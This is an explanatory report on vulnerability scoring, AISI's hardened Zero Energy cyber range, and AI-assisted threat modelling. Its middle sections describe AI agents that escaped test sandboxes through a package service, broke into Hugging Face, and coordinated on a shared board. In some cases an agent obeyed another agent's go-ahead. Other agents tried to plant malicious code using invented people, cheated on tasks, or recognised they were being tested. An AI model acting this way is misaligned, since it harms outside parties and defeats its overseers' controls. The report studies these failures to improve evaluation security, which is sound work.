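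A common policy is to fix every flaw that scores 7 or more. According to the Folsom Local News press release, this can mean acting on over half of all published vulnerabilities. Half of 318,000 flaws would be 159,000 repairs. Even if those included all 19,000 flaws with known exploitation, only about one repair in eight would address a flaw that attackers are known to have used.

EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, tries to do better by learning from past exploitation and publishing a new probability for each flaw every day. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* judges ratings by two measures:

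coverage = exploited flaws selected / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws selected / all flaws selected.

Any useful policy lies between fixing every flaw, which gives perfect coverage but poor efficiency, and fixing only one flaw that attackers are certain to use, which gives perfect efficiency but almost no coverage. The right balance depends on what repairs cost and how much damage a missed flaw could do.

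EPSS is improving but still far from perfect. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes a test from May 2026 that measures how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 0.633. Because the score measures ranking, 0.633 doesn't mean that 63 per cent of the forecasts were right.

The benefit of fixing more flaws can fall quickly, as Empirical Security's figures for its separate commercial model illustrate. The company says that 90 per cent of the flaws the model ranked in its top 2 per cent were later exploited, and that these made up 75 per cent of all exploited flaws. To cover 90 per cent of exploited flaws, a customer would have to fix the top 7 per cent. If both figures describe the same set of flaws, only about 7 per cent of the additional repairs would address an exploited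 flaw. These are the vendor's own results for its product, and results may differ for a customer's own software.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) assessed EPSS less favourably. It examined the 1,226 flaws then in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Fewer than 20 per cent had received an EPSS probability above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4 per cent had received no score. Among the flaws with a score, at most about a quarter had exceeded 0.5.

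The study concludes that EPSS may not reliably predict exploitation. This is a little harsh, because a low probability can be correct. If EPSS gave a hundred flaws a 10 per cent chance each and attackers exploited ten of them, the forecasts would be well calibrated, yet all ten would count as misses under a 0.5 cut-off. The missing scores are a more serious limitation, because EPSS scores only published vulnerabilities and so can't flag a zero-day. The study also predates version 5, which may do better.

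The same study looked at Microsoft's Exploitability Index. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, the sample came from 600 flaws in Microsoft's monthly updates. Only 13 of the Microsoft flaws examined were on CISA's list. By the Index's own definition, all 13 should have had the highest rating, but Microsoft had rated them lower. Thirteen cases are too few to calculate a useful error rate, but they show that a low rating from the software's maker isn't a safe reason to skip a patch.

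CISA's list is the most dependable of the four when a flaw is on it, because attackers have already exploited that flaw. A flaw's absence from the list is much less informative. Empirical Security counts about 15 times as many exploited flaws as the list contained in the 2025 study. *Ties at the Top* adds that the date CISA lists a flaw doesn't show when exploitation began, so attackers may already be using a flaw while a company waits for CISA to list it.

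A rating also doesn't establish whether an attack path is feasible on a given network. EPSS can correctly predict widespread attacks on a program that a company has isolated from the internet, and it can give a low score to a flaw that completes a chain leading to the company's customer records. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes a fifth system, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, that partly addresses this. It combines current attacks, severity and how exposed the vulnerable software is, and gives a decision instead of a number. Someone still has to assess that exposure correctly, and Anthropic's approved list is an example of how easily a system's owner can get it wrong.

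AI could also make some of these forecasts go out of date faster. EPSS is trained on records of past exploitation, mostly from when exploits were harder to write. Its developers retrain it regularly, so its scores should eventually reflect exploits that are easier to write, but only after attackers have started using them. A company that postpones a fix because of a low score should therefore keep checking the score.

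## Zero Energy, a test network with no known way through

Each rating covers a single flaw, but an attacker has to get across a whole network. Companies often ask experts to check whether anyone could. In late 2026, AISI in effect tested such a check. Experts had looked for a complete attack path through a simulated network called Zero Energy and found none. Two OpenAI models then got through it in every run they finished.

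### Building a range without a planted route

Zero Energy, which AISI made public on 1 December 2026, has no attack path built in for models to find, unlike AISI's earlier ranges. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the range's purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit an attack path in a company network whose design has already been through threat modelling and a security review.

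AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, as Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). SpecterOps had also helped build The Last Ones, according to its *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026). The company also works with OpenAI on red teaming, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

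Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of Windows accounts. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted traffic between machines, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that tries to block malicious activity). To solve the range, a model had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave the models that goal but no method, passwords or internet access.

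### Typical runs and the best run

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The most widely reported result is GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The median is the better guide to what an attacker should expect, though it is still a very low price for control of a company's research network.

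Some news reports said that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time the model took to pass the test with the time people took to build it. The comparison does not show how long human attackers would need, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The range therefore provides no direct figure for uplift.

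Twelve successes are enough to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5 per cent. But all 23 successful runs were on the same network. Another network might have no feasible path, or one that the model rarely finds, and further runs on Zero Energy would not reveal that.

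GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that the network was safe from weaker models, because Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, as AISI acknowledges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, the limit it used for some of its shorter hacking tasks, at least half of those 12 successes would have counted as failures.

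The way the two Astra models worked surprised AISI most. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

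### How minor weaknesses form a path

AISI gives only a general description of what the review missed: some accounts with more permissions than they needed, leftover credentials, missing patches, and some sign-in settings that were too weak. Most companies would find all of these in their networks, and an auditor might reasonably call each one minor.

The invented archive can have the same four faults. Suppose its owners have repaired the hatch and locked the caretaker's key away. Reception still hands out visitor badges without checking anyone's identity. The badges also open the staff room, an arrangement someone once made for convenience. A note in a staff-room drawer gives the alarm code for the strongroom corridor. The strongroom's lock has a known fault, and the owners have had the replacement part since the summer but haven't fitted it.

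A thief who uses all four faults in order can steal the file, but an inspector who judged each fault separately could find a good reason not to worry about it. The inspector could reason that visitors can't reach anything important, the staff room contains nothing worth stealing, the code is useless to anyone who can't get into the staff room, and the faulty lock is behind an alarm. Each of these reasons relies on another barrier that also has a fault.

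To catch this, a reviewer has to consider combinations of weaknesses. A list of 40 minor weaknesses contains 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and more than 91,000 groups of four, without counting the different orders in which an attacker could use them. Nearly all of these combinations are useless to an attacker. A human reviewer has to rely on experience to choose which ones to examine, while an agent can keep trying them overnight for the price of its tokens. Attack graphs of the kind Singhal and Ou analysed can automate some of this work, but only for weaknesses that someone has already recorded.

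Human red teams have found such paths in real organisations for years. In an exercise that CISA reported in 2024, a team took over one part of a network but got stuck because it had no credentials for the Windows part. In a parallel attempt, the team got into the Windows part through phishing and found unsecured administrator credentials, which led to control of the whole Windows network. Someone who saw only the first attempt might have concluded that the separation between the two parts was working.

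CISA more recently tested two critical infrastructure organisations and gained extensive control of both. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA identified no zero-days. The attack paths consisted of weaknesses in configuration, credentials and permissions, so the weaknesses in AISI's artificial network were realistic.

A review can also find a weakness and still leave the organisation exposed. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a different assessment, in which an organisation's leaders gave low priority to a vulnerability that their own security team had identified. The leaders had misjudged both how likely an attacker was to exploit it and how much damage that would cause.

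A month before AISI published its results, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. He said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AISI's description of "original and experimental security research" seems to contradict this, but both could be right, since it may take original research to work out how to combine several ordinary weaknesses.

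### A setup error and assumed compromise

The most important complication is that the builders misconfigured the network, which let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had intended them to break in from outside first. It therefore treats the result as a test of assumed compromise, though the models still had no login credentials.

Security testers often choose to start inside the network. In a large organisation, someone will eventually open a malicious attachment, and the owners want to know how far the attacker could get afterwards. Starting inside also saves the testers from spending most of their time trying to get in. But the result covers only part of an attack from outside, because it doesn't show how likely the attacker is to get in.

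Suppose an attacker can get inside one company in fifty, and every company has a network like Zero Energy with nobody watching it. Out of 1,000 companies, about 20 would lose control of their research sections. At the median, the internal part of those 20 attacks would cost $3,360 in total. The other 980 companies would be safe because the attacker never got inside, with almost no help from their internal defences.

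AISI plans to separate the two parts in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it. If a model succeeded in three of 12 runs from outside and all 12 from inside, breaking in would be the harder part. Similar success rates from both would suggest that the boundary of a hardened network adds little difficulty for the model.

### The other conditions of the test

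| Condition | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Nobody responded to alerts | Raised it, compared with a monitored network |
| Cyber safeguards were off | Raised it, compared with the public product |
| One group of Windows protections was off | Probably raised it |
| Patches dated from before September 2026 | Raised it, compared with a fully patched network |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear |
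| The models had no internet access | Probably lowered it |
| Nobody guided the models | Probably lowered it |

The test's main limitation is probably the absence of defenders. Endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI investigated its alerts or tried to remove the attacker. AISI therefore can't say whether a model would have avoided detection, kept its access or caused real damage. The goal was also narrow, because a model that gained administrative control did not have to find valuable research or get it out of the network.

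The median run took 15.4 hours, which gives defenders some time. If the runs began at 6 p.m., half would still be going at about 9:20 the next morning, when a security team that works office hours might notice something. The best run would have finished before midnight. A team that works around the clock has a much better chance of catching the attack, as long as somebody acts on the alerts.

Real defenders don't always notice an intrusion. In CISA's recent tests of two organisations, only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate how often defenders miss an attack, but the result shows that a test network with no response team is less unrealistic than it sounds.

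How much the missing safeguards matter depends on who is attacking. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for people who want broader access. In OpenAI's tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards completed only 2.4 per cent of requests for an exploit, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect to repeat AISI's result. AISI's test more closely matches the position of an attacker who can get around the safeguards, or who will one day have an equally capable open-weight model.

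AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well with its virtual machine setup. One of them is designed to protect stored credentials and might have blocked some of the models' steps. The old patches are a less serious objection. They were at least ten weeks out of date by the November runs, which is bad practice but not unusual.

The network's simplicity could have helped the models, because there was less to explore than in a real network, or hindered them, because there were fewer ways in. It had no employees to deceive, no cloud accounts and no forgotten, decade-old systems. Zorz notes that few organisations today run everything on their own premises, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a company that keeps most of its data with a cloud provider.

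AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the models' performance. That is a fair description of the models' abilities on this network under these conditions. In a real attack, an active security team could push the success rate well below what AISI measured, so the findings shouldn't be treated as a minimum there.

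### How much a clean review is worth

A review that finds no path should make a defender more confident. How much more depends on how likely a path was in the first place and how good the reviewers are at finding one. Let π be the chance, before the review, that the network has a feasible path, and s the chance that the reviewers would find it if it existed. If they never report a path that isn't there, the chance that one remains after a clean review is

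π(1 − s) / (1 − πs).

With invented values, this gives:

| Chance that reviewers find an existing path | Chance of a path after a clean review, if it was 50% before | If it was 90% before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

If a network probably had a path to begin with, a good review that finds none still leaves a lot of doubt. CISA's teams got through at both organisations they recently tested, so 90 per cent may be the more sensible starting point for a large real network. Nobody knows s for the Zero Energy review. We can infer little from one miss except that s was below 100 per cent, because even excellent reviewers occasionally miss things.

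The setup error makes it harder to judge how wrong the experts were. They may have been right about AISI's intended threat model, where the attacker starts outside, since no model is yet known to have gotten through from there. But they were too optimistic about how secure the network was against an attacker who was already inside.

Design reviewers check whether a network would be secure if engineers built it as planned. The misconfiguration was not part of the plan, so even a perfect design review would have missed it. The missing stack canary in FreeBSD was a similar case. To know whether a path is feasible, a defender has to examine the network as it actually runs.

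Adding reviewers helps less than it seems if they all work from the same documents, because if a diagram leaves out the relevant connection, they will all miss it. A second reviewer is more useful doing a different job, such as attacking the running system.

A strong model can now do that job cheaply. Suppose there is still a 64 per cent chance of a path after a clean review, and a model would find an existing path in 80 per cent of runs. One failed run would lower the chance to about 26 per cent. Further failed runs would lower it by less than they would if the runs were independent, because a model that misses a path once may miss it every time. The 80 per cent figure is also only a guess for any network other than Zero Energy. An organisation that tests a copy of its network has to make sure the copy has the same faults as the original, or it may repeat Cloudflare's mistake of testing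 a quiet server.

A review that finds no attack path can also go out of date while the network stays the same, because attackers improve. Judging by AISI's runs, the review of Zero Energy would have looked sound when tested with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. Testing with GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, made it look wrong. Reviewers should therefore state which attackers they considered and when they reached their conclusion. "No path that a small criminal group could use in mid-2026" is easier to reconsider later than "no path", which people may rely on for years.

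### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results, with Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports, the NCSC sees "a significant step up in cyber capability" but doesn't regard the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

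The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some real networks in UK organisations. It is most concerned about organisations that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which is mainly for essential services. This seems reasonable because Zero Energy followed many good practices that weaker networks lack, although the models did not have to get past its boundary.

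The NCSC also expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, which is close to what it said in March. KBY Technologies adds that detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

The NCSC's advice has three priorities:

- **Systems connected to the internet.** Organisations should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online and move many other systems behind identity checks or a company's private network. They should patch the rest within hours instead of days and monitor it continuously. For each system that stays exposed, they should know that it is there, maintain it fast enough, and be able to detect suspicious activity, isolate the system and recover it.
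- **Old systems.** If nobody can scan, patch or monitor a system that faces the internet, its owner should replace or remove it. Until then, the owner should assume that an attacker may already have compromised it.
- **Everything else.** Organisations should use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, or multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't available. They should also remove unsupported software, test their backups and rehearse their response to an incident.

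Securing the boundary first makes sense even though the models skipped it in this test. If an attacker who gets inside is almost certain to succeed, the chance of getting inside determines the chance of the whole attack, and halving it halves the risk. The weaknesses that AISI found behind the boundary are also harder to remove, because a company can list its internet-facing systems much more easily than every excess permission. But a company that secures only the boundary has no protection from an employee's mistake or from a zero-day in the boundary equipment itself.

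Patching within hours is also risky, since a faulty patch can interrupt a service. A hospital may reasonably hesitate to update a critical system in the middle of the day. With fewer exposed systems, there are fewer patches to rush.

The NCSC says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, especially where an organisation accepted a risk because an attack would have taken too much skill or effort. The organisation may have judged that risk correctly at the time.

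The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. KBY Technologies cites AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September 2026, they would catch up to it between January and early March 2027. The estimate is rough, and Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits suggests that the lag may be longer for the hardest skills. Still, a company that plans to replace an exposed old system at the end of 2027 should probably assume that attackers will have a comparable model without safeguards for most of that year.

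## Two 2026 tests in which AI agents acted outside the test environment

The models that attacked Zero Energy had no internet access. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them off it and broke into another company. AISI had allowed agents to use the open internet in cyber tests until later that month, when some of them used it to act against real people. Both organisations test AI agents' hacking abilities professionally, yet both misjudged what their test set-ups would allow.

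### The package service in OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI was running *ExploitGym*, the test in which agents turn known flaws into exploits. It had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". Agents had no direct internet connection and could install software packages only through a service inside OpenAI's network that fetched the packages and kept copies.

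OpenAI relied on that service as the boundary, but the service itself needed an internet connection. Another company made the service, and it had flaws that neither that company nor OpenAI knew about. Agents found some of these flaws and used them to reach the internet through the service. The agents had no direct connection, but an agent's isolation also depends on what the programs it can reach are able to do. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude's approved addresses when it treated a destination with many functions as if it had only one.

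OpenAI also meant most agents to work separately, but in this case it had given them too much access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents shared one login for the package service, so they could leave files there for each other. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to communicate this way.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's report from August describes wider access, including code run on 41 production servers and downloads of four private code repositories.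 Hugging Face was still assessing the damage when it published, so the two accounts are compatible.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the incident with METR. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data, but OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and, according to METR (2026), provided a broader set after the investigators pointed out gaps.

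### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an *ExploitGym* run that was using the package service to move around the network. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

They were judging a real attack path that agents had already partly followed. One possible reason for the mistake is that people expect hacking in a hacking test, which makes an alert from one easy to dismiss.

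On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through another previously unknown flaw in the same product. By the restart, agents had already exploited at least two flaws in the service in about six weeks. That was a good reason to expect more, and blocking the known routes would not fix flaws that OpenAI had yet to find.

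OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing about this incident. An alert also achieves nothing if the people who receive it let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

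### Internet access with an unwritten limit

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
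|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 21 per cent of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

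In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. None of the agents had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

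The only thing keeping the agents away from real people was their understanding of the task. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

OpenAI reports that AISI classed GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the range. That rule is sensible, but nothing in the test set-up enforced it.

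### What an agent cannot do and what it has been told not to do

A technical barrier limits what an agent can do, whatever it is trying to achieve. An instruction only affects what it tries. For an agent to do something forbidden, it has to try and it has to succeed:

P(forbidden act) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries).

OpenAI ran its test without many of the measures that discourage agents from trying to act outside the test environment, and relied on making such attempts almost certain to fail. AISI had made it possible for agents to contact outsiders, so whether they did depended almost entirely on whether they tried.

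After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its task during *ExploitGym*. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get could cut that rate more than a hundredfold.

Even so, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large test. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of agents would attack an outside company, and that better instructions cut this to 0.05 per cent. Among 10,000 agents acting independently, about five would still attack, and the chance of at least one attack would be

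1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and they shared what they found, so one agent's success could help many others.

An agent may also understand a limit and still cross it. In OpenAI's test, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. It treated the message as permission, although the other agent had no authority to give any. Other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but this did little to protect Hugging Face because hundreds of others carried on.

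AISI had mixed evidence in August and could not be sure whether its agents had known they were dealing with real people. If an agent believed the people were part of the test, an instruction to leave real people alone might not have stopped it, whereas a block on internet access would not have depended on what the agent believed.

When evaluators say that an agent cannot leave a sandbox, they usually mean that nobody has found a way out yet, and a more capable model may find one. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident. It now says in its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and recommends using several independent controls.

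Making barriers independent is the difficult part, because barriers that share a weak component can fail together. OpenAI relied on the same package service to keep agents off the internet and away from each other, and the service failed at both.

Irregular made a different mistake in its own tests. *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was unintentionally available in a few cases, and that some models then took offensive action in the real world. Irregular's evaluators thought they had blocked access when they had allowed it. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test would probably have revealed the mistake, but reading the design would not have.

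Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises evaluators to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, which is in effect a threat model with the agent as the attacker. It also advises them to give the agent credentials that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

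### Tasks with no solution

In both incidents, some agents faced tasks that they could not solve in the intended way. *ExploitGym* has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others.

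Many of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They had read about the public version of the test, which also checks how an agent got its answer, and kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra attacks could not have improved the agents' scores.

In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Better tasks should reduce the number of attempts to go beyond the task, but evaluators still need barriers to stop the rest. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for another way to complete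 it.

### Safer tests and what they lose in realism

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. The NCSC supported the work. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access.

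AISI has resumed most of its evaluations but describes the changes as a first phase. In August it acknowledged that no organisation's defences stay sufficient indefinitely. Live monitoring, for instance, can miss things, and a model that is good at finding unknown flaws may find one in the new controls.

Taking a test offline also makes it less like a real attack. Attackers can look up documentation, download tools and deceive people, so an agent that fails without the internet might succeed with it. A defender who treats the offline result as the limit of what AI can do could dismiss a feasible attack path.

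Evaluators can recover some of this realism by supplying tools from inside the test network. OpenAI's package service did this, but its live internet connection made it dangerous. It is safer to copy approved tools into the environment beforehand and then cut the connection, but evaluators then have to guess which tools the agent will need.

Testers can also simulate the outside world. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Nobody outside the test was at risk, but an agent may realise that the people and projects are fake. In April, AISI had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. If an agent recognises a test, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it would do to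 a real target.

Some features that make a test informative also make it riskier. AISI found earlier that low token limits can hide a model's abilities, but OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board. Zero Energy had no known solution, which made it a good test of a hardened network but also the sort of task that had led agents to misbehave in July. Evaluators who want long runs on problems that may be impossible should therefore first test the barriers around the test environment, using a model at least as capable as the one under evaluation.

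## Checking AI-suggested attack paths in a government cloud system

AISI has also had AI models attack its own systems, where its engineers could check each suggestion against the real configuration. In a two-week exercise it described in 2026, it used the models to look for misconfigurations in its cloud research platform. The models suggested many attack paths, including a five-step path that worked. Many others sounded just as serious, but an attacker would have gained little from them or could not have used them at all.

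### The assumed attacker and the three methods

The target was a staging deployment, a separate copy of the platform with no real data or production users. AISI reports that the findings applied equally to the live platform.

AISI assumed that the attacker already had a researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine and could run commands on it. That describes a dishonest researcher, but also an outsider who has taken over a researcher's account. The attacker's goals were to get past permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data and steal credentials. AISI used several frontier models, which it doesn't name, in three ways:

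| Method | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code analysis | Asked a commercial coding agent to review the platform's private code | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them overrated |
| Automated probing | Built a test in which an agent with ordinary access tried to reach forbidden information | Found the misconfiguration behind the five-step path |
| Guided red-teaming | Approved each of the agent's actions and followed the best leads by hand | Found the same misconfiguration |

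The misconfiguration was in how the platform isolated its users from each other. An ordinary user could combine five independent steps to impersonate other people and reach their data and running work, without the victims doing anything. One model found this path for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. They fixed it, along with other flaws in access control, infrastructure settings and the supply chain.

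The source-code reports were much less reliable. Some described trade-offs that AISI had made deliberately. Others described real weaknesses, but the model hadn't checked another part of the code that already protected against them. AISI sometimes had a second model filter the reports, but its engineers still compared them with the code and the live system. This method was the easiest to start, but it took the most human time because only experienced engineers who knew the platform could separate the important reports from the rest.

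The time engineers spend checking reports can easily cost more than the AI. In an invented example, if a model produces 50 serious-looking reports and an engineer who costs £70 an hour needs two hours to check each one, the checking costs £7,000. That is seven times AISI's upper limit for all the tokens in the project.

The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, which were identical in the staging copy and the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials, though a more patient attacker might not have made so many attempts.

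### What threat-modelling methods catch and miss

AISI's description of the attacker is a simple threat model. AISI doesn't report using any of the more formal methods that security teams have developed, but the five-step path is a useful example for seeing what each method would have caught.

Most of these methods begin with the attacker's starting position and goal, and the system's trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where requests or data pass between parties with different permissions, such as the line between two researchers' workspaces. Once a team has written these down, it can reject some reports quickly. For example, a flaw that only an administrator can use doesn't help AISI's assumed attacker, and a flaw that only lets researchers see their own files doesn't cross a trust boundary.

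The written boundaries describe only the intended design, which was also a weakness of the Zero Energy review. AISI presumably knew that researchers shouldn't be able to reach each other's data, but the settings meant to enforce this were wrong.

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s and named after six kinds of threat. Reviewers ask whether each kind could affect a given part of the system, which helps them consider threats beyond those they already have in mind.

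| Threat | Meaning | In AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing as someone else | The path let one user impersonate others |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Not a stated goal, though the models found supply-chain weaknesses |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action afterwards | Not a stated goal, though impersonation could put the wrong name in the logs |
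| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone who shouldn't see it | The path reached other users' data |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Not a stated goal |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one shouldn't have | The agent raised its own privileges |

A reviewer using STRIDE would have had to ask whether one researcher could impersonate another. That was the right question, but the reviewer might well have answered that the isolation prevented it. Reviewers also usually apply STRIDE to one component or connection at a time, so they can miss a path that depends on five small weaknesses in different places.

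Attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, deal better with combinations. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches below it are either alternatives, any one of which is enough, or steps that are all necessary. If every step has an estimated cost, the cheapest attack follows from two rules:

cost of alternatives = the lowest cost among them

cost of necessary steps = the sum of their costs.

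Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker could read a researcher's data by bribing a colleague for £20,000, by paying a thief £2,000 to steal an unlocked laptop, or by completing five technical steps that each take £1,000 of a specialist's time. Stealing the laptop is cheapest, so the defender locks up the laptops. If an AI agent can do each technical step for £30, the technical branch falls from £5,000 to £150 and becomes the cheapest. The tree still has the right branches, but a defender using the old prices would protect the laptops first instead of blocking the technical steps.

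Outdated cost estimates in an attack tree are easy to update, but a missing branch is harder to notice because people can draw only the attacks they think of. AISI's engineers found the five-step path unintuitive, so if they had drawn a tree before the exercise, it probably wouldn't have included that path.

An attack graph built from actual permissions doesn't depend on anybody thinking of the path. Software reads which accounts can use which machines, roles and data, and records each of these as a link. It then starts with the set of things the attacker controls, R₀, and repeatedly adds whatever that set can reach:

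Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {everything that something in Rₖ can reach}.

The search ends when a round adds nothing new. If the goal is in the set, the graph contains a path to it. The search finds a five-link path in five rounds, even if the path looks strange to an engineer.

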